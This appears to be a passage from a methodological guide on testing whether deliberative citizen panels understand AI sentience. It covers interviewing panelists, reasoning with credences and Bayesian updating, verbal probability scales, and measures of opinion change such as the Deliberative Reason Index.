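Interviewers should talk to panelists within a few days of the vote, if possible before the press reports the verdict. After that, panelists may start to repeat the reasons they have given friends or journalists. The Omagh participants' lists of reasons shrank noticeably within a month, so late interviews would also mix what panelists understood when they voted with what they still remembered.

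If a panel is small, testers can interview every member. The People's Panel on AI, which followed public events around the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023, had only 11 members, and one interviewer could talk to a group of that size in two or three days. For a panel of 150, testers can divide members by their vote on the main proposal (for or against) and their quiz score (low, middling or high), then choose four people at random from each of the six groups, which gives 24 interviews. Asking for volunteers would produce a sample of confident, talkative people. Testers should also try to reach people who dropped out, because some may have left when they could no longer follow the science.

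Panelists are more inclined to try to please an interviewer face to face than on paper. The interviewer should therefore be someone who did not work on the panel and does not know the panelist's vote or quiz score. It also helps to ask questions with no obviously pleasing answer and to invite criticism, for example by asking, "Which session was the hardest to follow, and where did it lose you?" Interviewers should avoid saying "great" or "exactly", because panelists take these words as a cue to stop thinking.

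A chatbot could hold all 150 interviews in an afternoon, and some people may find it easier to admit confusion to a machine. But the fourth question is about how much weight to give a chatbot's talk of loneliness, and panelists might answer it more politely, or more defiantly, if a chatbot is asking. Organisers who want to use one should first randomly assign pilot participants to either a human interviewer or the chatbot, then compare the scores.

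Reports on panels often quote a few articulate members, and readers assume that the others understood as much. Testers should publish how many interviewees earned each score on each question, and quote low-scoring answers as well as high-scoring ones.

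## Testing whether panelists can reason with probabilities of sentience

A panelist who can explain every theory in the briefing may still misread the probability given at the end. Suppose an expert says that an AI system has a 22 per cent chance of being conscious. One panelist may conclude that the system is dimly aware, and another that about one in five such systems has feelings. Both have misunderstood the expert, and asking them to explain global workspace theory would not reveal either mistake.

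The expert's number is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Panelists who are going to hear credences need four skills:

1. Reading a credence as uncertainty. A credence of 0.22 means that the expert thinks the system is probably not conscious. It leaves open how rich the system's experience would be if it had any.
2. Keeping "likely if the theory is true" apart from "likely". An expert may think that a system is almost certainly conscious if a theory is true, and still bet against it because they doubt the theory.
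3. Combining several theories into one credence, with more weight on the more plausible theories.
4. Revising a credence by a sensible amount when new evidence arrives.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and no expert has proposed them. Suppose exactly one of three theories of consciousness is true. For each theory, a panelist receives a weight (the credence that the theory is true) and a theory-conditional credence (the probability that a particular AI system is conscious if that theory is true).

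| Theory | Weight | Theory-conditional credence | Weight × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.22** |

The overall credence is the sum of the last column:

P(conscious) = (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.22

People who dislike decimals can picture 1,000 equally plausible ways the world might be. Theory A is true in 500 of them, and the system is conscious in 200 of those. Theory B is true in 300, and the system is conscious in none. Theory C is true in 200, and the system is conscious in 20. The system is therefore conscious in 220 of the 1,000. Briefers should avoid speaking of 1,000 chatbots, because that would wrongly teach panelists that about one chatbot in five has feelings.

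Wrong answers to this question are useful because most of them point to a particular error.

| Answer | Probable error |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | The panelist took the highest figure in the credence column |
| 0.17 | The panelist averaged 0.4, 0 and 0.1 and ignored the weights |
| "It is 22 per cent conscious" | The panelist calculated correctly but took the result for an amount of consciousness |
| "Fifty-fifty, since experts disagree" | The panelist turned disagreement into a probability of one half |

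The last answer is common in other surveys. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people often say "50 per cent" when they mean that they have no idea. In this example the weights already reflect the experts' disagreement, and the answer is still 0.22.

Two wrong answers to this question could each come from more than one mistake. Theory A has both the largest weight and the highest credence, so a panelist who answers 0.4 may have picked the highest number or trusted the most plausible theory. The credences of 0.4, 0 and 0.1 add up to 0.5, so "50 per cent" could also come from adding the column. A second version avoids both problems by using weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and credences of 0.6, 0 and 0.1. The correct answer is 0.20. Taking the highest credence gives 0.6, trusting the most plausible theory gives 0, ignoring the weights gives 0.23, and adding the credences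 gives 0.7.

To test whether panelists can revise a probability, testers can add a discovery to the original numbers. For example, an experiment on human brains might produce a result that is twice as likely under theory A as under B or C, appearing in 80 per cent of the worlds where A is true and 40 per cent of the others. That leaves 400 worlds for A, 120 for B and 80 for C, or 600 in all. If the result provides no further evidence about the machine itself, the system is conscious in 160 of the A worlds and 8 of the C worlds, so the new credence is 168/600, or 0.28.

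A panelist who answers 0.44 has doubled the old total, and one who answers 0.4 has treated theory A as proven. Someone who says "a bit higher than before" has understood the main point and should get most of the marks.

Evidence can also concern the machine. If engineers discover that the system has a structure that is important according to theory A, the credence that the system is sentient if A is true might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the overall credence from 0.22 to 0.42. Panelists should be able to say which kind of evidence they have heard. They should also recognise evidence that changes these credences very little, such as a chatbot's claim to be conscious.

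A harder question drops the assumption that one of the listed theories must be true. Theory A keeps its weight of 0.5 and B its 0.3, but the remaining 0.2 goes to theories that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can say how probable sentience would be under those theories, so its total probability could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40. A panelist who gives this range has understood more than one who gives a single number.

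### A model that organisers might show to a panel

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale calculation of this kind, which combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. The stances range from scientific theories such as global workspace theory to the informal view that a system is conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Most of the team works at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

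The model starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each indicator. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention or intelligence. Each stance specifies which features matter and how much. For every stance, the calculation begins with the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six, and raises or lowers it based on the evidence. The researchers then average the results.

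For large language models from 2024, the median result ranged from 0.02 on two stances, one of which looks for analogies with living organisms, to 0.57 on a stance that looks for cognitive complexity. Averages with equal weights for all 13 stances came out as follows:

| System | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.47 |
| Language models from 2024 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 |

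The team also tried weights based on how plausible 13 experts found each stance. The figure for language models stayed at 0.08, although the experts disagreed considerably.

A panelist who saw this table would probably conclude that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious. Shiller and colleagues say this would be a mistake, because the results depend heavily on the prior, and they chose one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows roughly how much the prior matters. On the cognitive complexity stance, the evidence raised the probability from one in six to 0.57. Evidence of the same strength would raise a prior of one half to about 0.87, and a prior of one in a hundred to only about 0.06.

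The comparisons are more robust, because the systems ranked in the same order whichever prior the researchers used, and the evidence shifted the probability in the same direction in nearly every case. A panelist has read the results correctly if they report that the evidence counts against consciousness in 2024's language models, but much less strongly than it does against consciousness in ELIZA.

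A good test question is whether the figure of 0.85 for humans means there is a 15 per cent chance that humans are not conscious. It doesn't, because the calculation leaves out what people know from their own experience. The low scores for humans on some stances mainly reflect a shortage of good indicators for those stances. Panelists who can explain this will probably also see why 0.08 is not simply the probability that a chatbot is conscious.

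Panelists who see only the average probability will miss the disagreement between the stances behind it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes its own framework for assessing AI consciousness, points out that the probabilities for language models were higher under the stances concerned with cognition and much lower under those concerned with biology. Equal weighting also makes the average depend on how the researchers divide up the field. They list two versions of recurrent processing theory, so that idea counts twice.

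When testers ask about "22 per cent conscious", they should tell panelists to assume that a system either is conscious or is not. The model makes this assumption, but some philosophers think consciousness comes in degrees. Shiller and colleagues note that people who hold such a view might interpret the output as an expected amount of consciousness. Organisers who want to use the model should also look for newer figures than those for 2024's systems, such as the results from an updated version that The Economist published in August 2026.

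### Coherence and accuracy

Nobody can score the accuracy of a panelist's credence about AI sentience because nobody knows the outcome, so a panelist who says 0.02 can't be ranked against one who says 0.6. When the outcome is known, as with weather forecasts, the usual penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.7, the penalty is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A lower average over many forecasts means better accuracy.

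Testers can instead score coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities fit together. Some checks are simple:

- The credence that a system is sentient cannot exceed the credence that it is conscious, because sentience is a kind of consciousness.
- The chance that conscious AI will exist by 2034 cannot exceed the chance that it will exist by 2100.
- The overall credence must lie between the lowest and highest theory-conditional credences.

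A stricter check uses the panelist's own numbers. In one part of the questionnaire, testers ask for a weight and a theory-conditional credence for each theory, and in another part they ask for an overall credence. Suppose a panelist gives the three theories in the example weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and accepts the experts' theory-conditional credences. Their overall credence should then be 0.09. If they report 0.30, interviewers can ask why. The panelist may have failed to combine the numbers, or may be allowing for a theory that the list left out.

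Testers have to ask the same person all these questions. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who estimated the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 gave a median of 60 per cent. Those who instead named the year in which the chance would reach 90 per cent gave a median of 2075. These medians conflict, but they came from different people answering different questions, so they are not evidence that any individual was incoherent.

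Coherence is also a weak standard. A person can meet it by giving every system a zero probability of sentience, or by being certain that anything able to talk can feel. Still, coherence is related to accuracy on questions with known answers. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that group estimates improved when the researchers gave more weight to people whose probabilities were coherent.

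The nearest thing to a test of accuracy is calibration on substitute questions, such as which of two cities is larger. Panelists answer each question and state how sure they are. If they are well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers they were 70 per cent sure of will be correct. A panel of 150 people answering 20 questions each produces 3,000 answers, enough to assess the group's calibration well. Twenty answers are too few to assess one person, since perhaps five of them will carry any given level of confidence.

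Good calibration on cities shows that panelists use "70 per cent" in the ordinary sense and know roughly how limited their knowledge of cities is, but not that their credences about AI sentience are reasonable. They have never had feedback on that subject, and their strongest intuitions may be wrong. Questions closer to the topic, such as whether a particular AI company will publish a welfare policy within six months, are better substitutes, but they test judgement about companies, and the answers may not be known until after the vote.

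### How quickly people learn

Most people are bad at revising probabilities until someone shows them how. In a standard problem, 3 per cent of a group of pregnant women carry a child with Down syndrome. A prenatal test is positive for 75 per cent of these women and for 5 per cent of the others. If a woman tests positive, the probability that her child has the condition is about 32 per cent, but many people say 75 per cent.

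The reason is easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. Of 10,000 women, 300 carry a child with Down syndrome, and 225 of them test positive. Of the other 9,700, 485 test positive. So 225 of the 710 positive results are correct, or 32 per cent. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 5 per cent of untrained people solve such problems when given percentages, and about 25 per cent when given natural frequencies.

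Three-quarters of people therefore still answer wrongly when they are simply given the counts. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach some students to turn percentages into these counts, called natural frequencies, and others to put the percentages into Bayes's rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the students who learned to use frequencies improved more at first and retained more later.

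A larger experiment had less simple results. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 515 German law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average. Students took one test before the courses, another on the same day and a third about eight weeks later. The test problems used percentages and had no diagram. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

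| Course | Before | Same day | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies in a "double tree" | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as schools teach it | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Natural frequencies in a divided square | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

A double tree is a diagram that splits the 10,000 women by condition, then by test result, and rejoins the branches so that all the positive results are together. The course that used it clearly produced better results than the others. Teaching natural frequencies without a diagram worked no better than the ordinary school method, which suggests that the choice of diagram matters at least as much as the use of counts. Students who took no course still improved by about ten points, which is another reason to compare a panel's gain with a control group's.

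Steib and colleagues also compared students' wrong answers with a list of known errors. In the prenatal problem, a student who answers 75 per cent has confused the chance of a positive test given the condition with the chance of the condition given a positive test, and one who answers 3 per cent has ignored the test. Every course made such errors less common.

A half-hour lesson with a double tree would fit easily into a panel's first day, but organisers should expect smaller gains than these. The participants were university students with an average age of about 22. Those with better mathematics grades generally learned more, although the immediate gain from the double tree hardly depended on grades. The students also practised the same kind of problem that was on the test. It is unknown whether the lesson would help anyone combine theories of consciousness.

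Forecasting courses teach a broader set of habits, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested such training in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events around the world. Forecasters randomly assigned to training were more accurate and better calibrated than those without it (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Working in teams also helped. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that, over four years of tournaments, a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with no training.

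That improvement is modest, though impressive for an hour of training. The volunteers had university degrees and enjoyed forecasting enough to keep doing it for months. Their questions also had answers, so they could learn from their mistakes. A panel on AI sentience could adopt the habit of asking how often confident claims about which beings can feel have turned out wrong, but it would have no way to check whether this made its credences more accurate.

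Jurors resemble panelists more than students or volunteer forecasters do, because the court summons them and they must reach a verdict after hearing experts disagree. In *Science in the Jury Box* (2011), Valerie Hans, David Kaye and colleagues showed a videotaped robbery trial to 480 people from a Delaware jury pool, who then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The evidence included a relatively weak kind of DNA match, from a hair. Jurors with more education and more training in science and mathematics understood the DNA evidence better.

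The prosecution's expert testified that the test would exclude 99.98 per cent of people. In a city of 100,000, about 20 people would match by chance. Jurors commit the "prosecutor's fallacy" if they conclude that the defendant is 99.98 per cent certain to be guilty. They commit the "defence attorney's fallacy" if they dismiss the match because 20 people share it, even though it rules out nearly everyone else in the city. Kaye, Hans and colleagues reported in 2007 that some jurors made each kind of mistake, but mistakes favouring the defence were more common.

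Both fallacies could easily occur on a panel. A member who hears that a system is 80 per cent likely to be conscious if theory A is true, and concludes that it is 80 per cent likely to be conscious overall, has made an error like the prosecutor's. A member who dismisses theory A as "only a theory" and gives it no weight has made an error like the defence's. The Delaware results are a reason to test for both, since organisers who worry only about panelists being too impressed by numbers may miss those who ignore them.

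### Words for probabilities

Experts could avoid some of these difficulties by using words instead of numbers. Since 2018, UK government analysts have widely used the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which gives each phrase a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
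| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Birch thinks panels need some kind of yardstick, but he objects that this one sets the threshold for "realistic possibility" too high, that a one-in-twenty chance isn't all that remote, and that "likely" covers everything from slightly better than even to three in four.

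The low end of the scale causes the most trouble for AI sentience. "Remote chance" covers both one in twenty and one in a million, a difference that matters to anyone who thinks precautions should begin at a non-negligible chance. The scale also has gaps between its ranges, and both the 0.22 in the worked example and the 0.08 from the Digital Consciousness Model fall into them. A panel would need a scale with more steps below 20 per cent.

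Birch would combine the yardstick with the confidence levels that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, which run from "very low" to "very high" depending on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. An expert might then say, "I have low confidence that sentience is highly unlikely in this system." Panelists have to distinguish the estimate ("highly unlikely") from the expert's confidence in it ("low"). A panelist who concludes from "low" and "unlikely" that the risk is tiny has misunderstood, because low confidence means that the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction.

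Readers tend not to follow official definitions of probability phrases. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports and found that they took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the authors intended. Interpretations improved when the numerical range appeared beside the words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested different ways of showing 924 people online the ranges in an American intelligence scale. Interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time without any guide and 66 per cent of the time with the range in brackets after each phrase. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a box that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase made much difference.

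A glossary at the back of the briefing booklet is therefore unlikely to help much. Experts should give the numerical range every time they use a probability phrase, on slides as well as in print. Even then, a third of interpretations may be wrong, so testers should show panelists each phrase in the sentence where it will appear and ask them to write down the percentage they think it means.

### Whether panelists need numbers at all

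Numbers are most useful when members have to compare a risk with a threshold. The typical American in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted to be about two-thirds sure before granting moral consideration. A panelist with that standard can apply it to "22 per cent", but not to "a real chance". People who use words can also agree without noticing that they mean different things. If one member takes "unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and another 35, they may vote for the same rule and be surprised by each other's reasons.

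Numerical probabilities, however, look more exact than they are, and a panel could waste an afternoon debating whether the figure is 8 or 12 per cent. They also give an advantage to members who are good at mathematics, and the rest of a panel chosen by lot should not end up deferring to those members. For the narrow task that Birch gives to citizens, it may be enough to know which options reduce the risk more and how sure the experts are.

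Some panelists may refuse on principle to name a number. Comșa agrees with the philosopher Tom McClelland that agnosticism is the only justified position on AI consciousness, so testers can hardly mark it as a mistake. A questionnaire should let people give a range or decline to answer, and it should distinguish agnosticism from "fifty-fifty". *From cacophony to hierarchy* interprets McClelland's position as a reason to spread one's credence over several kinds of theory. Someone who spread it evenly in the worked example would arrive at 17 per cent.

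The best compromise is to give panelists probability words with numerical ranges in brackets and leave the arithmetic to a facilitator or a spreadsheet. Panelists can then change the weights to see how much the total depends on which theory they believe. All panelists should be tested on what a credence means and on the difference between "likely" and "likely if the theory is true", because they need to understand these things even if a spreadsheet does the arithmetic. They need to be tested on calculating a combined credence only if their panel has to produce one.

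## Reading changes of opinion

If support for legal protections for AI systems rises from 30 per cent of a panel before the briefing to 50 per cent afterwards, the shift does not necessarily mean that members learned something. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) points out that opinions in a group can also change through polarisation, when people who already lean the same way push one another further, whether or not anyone has understood more.

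Opinions are still worth tracking. A survey before the event shows whether the people who agreed to come already leaned one way, and surveys during it show which session changed their opinions. A private survey at the end records what each member thinks, which a jointly written recommendation can hide. Organisers have to combine these answers with the comprehension test results to find out whether the change was related to understanding.

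### Four combinations of learning and change

A panelist may or may not learn from the briefing, and may or may not change their mind. The examples below are invented.

| | Changed their opinion | Kept their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from the briefing** | Thought no machine could ever feel, found out why some scientists disagree, and now wants precautions | Can explain all five theories, but still wants to be two-thirds sure before accepting any cost |
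| **Did not learn** | Could not follow the science, but wants protections after a touching conversation with a chatbot | Arrived certain that chatbots suffer, and ignored the experts |

The two people who kept their opinions look identical in an opinion survey. Testers can tell them apart only by giving them a quiz or asking them for the other side's best reasons. The two who changed their minds also look alike until testers compare their comprehension scores and ask why they changed their minds. Testers should look at final scores as well as gains, since members who already knew the science will show no gain.

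All this requires each person's answers, linked by an anonymous code, because published totals don't show whether the people who learned were the ones who changed their minds. Suppose that on each of two 100-person panels, 60 members learned from the briefing and 34 changed their minds. On the first panel, 30 of the 60 learners changed their minds, but only 4 of the other 40 did. On the second, 20 learners and 14 others did, so learners changed their minds no more often than anyone else.

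Some apparent changes of opinion are noise, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. A control group that receives no briefing shows how often this happens. If 15 per cent of the controls switch sides, a similar share of the panel would probably have switched without the briefing too.

Even on the panel where most of the opinion change came from members who learned, learning may not have caused it. Attentive people may do better on quizzes and also be more easily persuaded by a good speech. To isolate a cause, organisers have to randomly assign people to different experiences. They can measure the effect of the whole event by withholding it from a control group, the effect of a session by changing the order of topics, and the effect of a film or chatbot demonstration by showing it to only half the tables. If they also assign people to tables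 at random, they can check whether members move towards the opinions their tablemates held at the start.

### Changing the order of topics in New Haven

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes the first deliberative poll designed to separate the effect of the organised discussions from that of the reading, the invitation and conversations at home. In March 2002, 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns spent a weekend considering whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses or keep control of their own.

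The researchers randomly divided the participants into 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions at the first telephone interview, after the first session and at the end. By the second questionnaire, both halves had received the same booklet and spent a morning in discussion, so the main difference between them was the topic they had discussed.

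In the table, support for tax sharing means support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing minus support for local control, on a scale from −1 to 1. The knowledge scores come from two factual questions on the subject.

| | First interview | After first session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for tax sharing: groups that discussed it first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Support for tax sharing: groups that discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
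| Correct answers on tax sharing: groups that discussed it first | 24% | 64% | 67% |
| Correct answers on tax sharing: groups that discussed the airport first | 27% | 34% | 52% |

The groups that began with tax sharing learned a lot about it and became more supportive of it. The groups that began with the airport barely changed their opinions of tax sharing at first, but largely caught up after their own session on it. This is good evidence that the sessions changed people's opinions on tax sharing, and that reading the booklet at home did not.

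The airport results were different. By the second questionnaire, groups that had discussed the airport had moved 0.17 points away from expansion on a similar scale, and the other groups had moved about half as far, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither set of groups changed much after that, so most of the small shift probably came from reading and conversation before the weekend.

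Farrar and colleagues think the reason is that people had already made up their minds about the airport. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion but mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start. If a panel on AI sentience meets after months of headlines about chatbots' feelings, its members might likewise change their opinions little, however much they learn.

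Knowledge of tax sharing and support for it rose together, but the experiment could not show that one caused the other, because the researchers randomised the discussion rather than what people learned. A session could have taught people facts and separately won them over through their neighbours' enthusiasm. The knowledge questions were also very simple. A person could know that state law allows towns to share tax revenue without being able to explain who would gain from it.

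A panel on AI sentience could copy the design by having participants at half its tables discuss consciousness science first while the others start with precautions. Discussing precautions would probably teach people some of the science, though, so pairing AI sentience with an unrelated topic would give a cleaner comparison. The unrelated topic would take up a large part of the weekend.

### Meta's Community Forum

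In October 2023 Meta worked with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to hold a weekend of online deliberation about how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They considered 38 proposals, including whether chatbots should seem as human as possible and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them. A control group of 1,108 other people answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

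These controls had also said they were interested in attending, which makes them a better comparison than people who had turned the event down. But only 39 per cent of those invited took part, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants may have been keener or had more free time than the controls. Before the event, the two groups gave similar ratings to most proposals in three of the countries. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36, although the largest gap was 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Chang and colleagues allowed for such gaps by comparing how far each group's ratings moved. This works if the ratings would have moved equally in both groups without the event.

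Many of the changes were small. For example, Brazilians' average support for letting people get a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person fell from 4.4 to 4.0 out of 10, and the changes in the other three countries were not statistically significant. An average can also change little when groups move in opposite directions. The share of Brazilian men who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 60 to 63 per cent, while among Brazilian women it fell from 53 to 49 per cent.

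Participants answered five knowledge questions before and after the briefing, and the materials contained all the answers. The table shows changes among participants without subtracting any change in the control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain on the five knowledge questions (percentage points) | 3.7 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work, after the event | 37% | 49% | 47% | 37% |
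| Rise in the share who thought AI had a positive impact (points) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Rise in the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot (points) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.8 |

German participants learned about three times as much as Brazilians on these questions, yet their opinion of AI's impact improved by almost the same amount. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the answers to the five questions don't show whether AI is good for the world. Still, the figures give no reason to think that learning caused the change. According to the last row, some participants apparently tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and their opinion may have improved simply because they liked it.

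Chang and colleagues also consider the unchanged opinions noteworthy, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is reasonable for participants who understood those arguments. But after a weekend event about chatbots, fewer than half the participants in each country could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work. The control group can help show that the event changed opinions, but not whether the participants who changed or kept their opinions had followed the discussion.

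### Comparing members' reasons with their preferences

Niemeyer and colleagues' Deliberative Reason Index measures whether panel members connect reasons to policies in the same way. The more similar two members' views on the science and the ethics are, the more similar the policies they want should be. A panel can therefore score high even if its members disagree.

Members first sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how far they agree with them. The researchers call these statements "considerations", and they include both facts and values. Members then rank a few policy options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the preferences. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 that their orders are exactly opposite. The gap between the two correlations shows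 how inconsistent the pair is. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula for the whole group:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Here is an invented panel of three, with only four statements and four options so that the sums stay short. The statements are:

- *Care*: "If an AI system might suffer, we should be careful with it."
- *Experts*: "Serious scientists think AI sentience is possible."
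- *Life*: "Only living things can feel."
- *Progress*: "Rules would hold back useful technology."

Dina ranks them care, experts, progress, life. Emil has the same order except that he puts life above progress. Farah's order is the reverse of Dina's. For two rankings of four items, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. Dina and Emil differ by one place on two items, so the sum is 2 and their correlation is 0.8.

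The policy options are a licence for developers, a voluntary code, more research and no action. Dina ranks them in that order and Farah in the opposite order. Before the discussion, Emil ranks research first, then the code, the licence and no action. Afterwards he ranks the code first, then the licence, research and no action. Nobody else changes anything.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies, before | Gap, before | Agreement on policies, after | Gap, after |
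|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina and Emil | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dina and Farah | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Emil and Farah | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

The average gap before the discussion is 0.4, so the index is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. After the discussion the index is 1, the highest possible score, although Dina and Farah still disagree about everything. Emil's policies now fit his reasons as well as Dina's and Farah's fit theirs.

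Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums. The score rose in 16 of them, and in 11 of those 16 the rise was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test. Using a statistical model, they estimated that deliberation raised the score by about 0.11 on average. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was among 12 Australians who discussed a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest. They had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign had divided them over what to do.

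Two of the studies had control groups. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, perhaps the closest of these subjects to AI sentience, the jury's index rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the controls' rose from 0.43 to 0.45. In a Swedish study, the scores of two deliberating groups rose by 0.19 and 0.24, while the controls' fell by 0.12. Across the 19 forums, scores improved most where members did more at the start to form themselves into a group, for example by working out their own discussion rules. This mattered especially on complex topics.

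These results are encouraging, but the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and the others may have reasoned less well. A panel's score can also rise because members leave. At one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index then improved. If the members most certain that machines cannot feel left a panel on AI sentience, its score could rise in the same way even if those who stayed had learned nothing.

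A more basic objection is that people might copy one another. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower the index, because people would adopt others' preferences without adopting their reasons. If Emil had copied Farah's policy preferences, the index would have fallen to −1.4. (The formula allows scores below −1, although Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum.) But if he had copied Dina's, it would have risen to about 0.73, because he already shared most of her considerations. The reply therefore fails when people copy those whose considerations they already mostly share, which may be more common.

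Their other replies are stronger. Members answered in private, so they gained nothing by pretending to agree. In the forums whose results the researchers plotted, pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and policies also became more consistent, which copying would not easily explain. The researchers accept that information alone can raise the index, and say its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. They found no sign that how experts framed the issue had driven the changes.

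The index does not check whether any consideration is true, because Niemeyer and colleagues wanted a measure that does not judge a group's conclusions from outside. A panel whose members all believed that scientists had proved that chatbots suffer, and who all ranked the policies accordingly, would therefore get an excellent score. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) warns that leaving some members' considerations or preferences out of the list of statements could cause shifts in agreement that nobody can explain. For instance, a survey on AI sentience that left out religious reasons could make a believer with consistent views appear inconsistent.

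Flechtner regards a rise in the index as necessary for successful deliberation but not sufficient, partly because a group may start with too few different views. Groups of five language models discussed citizens' assembly topics politely and gave reasons for their positions, but they began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, and their index scores improved only slightly. Organisers of a human panel should report how far apart members' views were at the start. They should also quiz members on the facts, since people can hold diverse and consistent views and still have the facts wrong.

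### What changes people's minds about AI consciousness

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports one main and four supplementary experiments with 3,455 participants in total. The researchers asked participants to imagine interacting with future AI systems whose behaviour, appearance and abilities were indistinguishable from a human's. On average, participants attributed about as much consciousness to even the most advanced system as to an ant, and far less than to a chimpanzee. Ratings for the more advanced systems varied greatly, with many very low and many very high.

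Ratings rose when experts said the system was conscious, when participants formed an emotional connection with it, when it had a physical body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came from a story in which a human gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories. *People Won't Believe AI Is Conscious*, from the podcast Am I?, describes the influence of expert consensus in similar studies by Caviola as only marginal. Experts may have more influence on a panel, because they speak in person and answer questions for hours.

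Each of these influences could move a panelist who learned nothing:

- An expert's endorsement is a sensible thing for a lay person to take into account, but a panelist can accept it without knowing which theory the expert relied on or why colleagues disagree.
- An emotional connection is not evidence of consciousness under any of the five theories in the briefing. A warm conversation during a demonstration could still change several votes.
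- A physical body matters to people who tie consciousness to living things, but a metal shell is not alive. A panelist who is more impressed by a robot than by the same program on a laptop may only be reacting to its appearance.
- The theories disagree about whether a digital copy of a brain would be conscious. A panelist who finds the copy convincing may have understood the dispute or may never have noticed it.

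Two panelists can give the same reason for changing their minds when only one of them has understood it. Interviewers can find out which one by changing the example. A panelist persuaded by the example of a digital copy should be able to say whether running the copy on a different type of chip would matter, and which experts would disagree.

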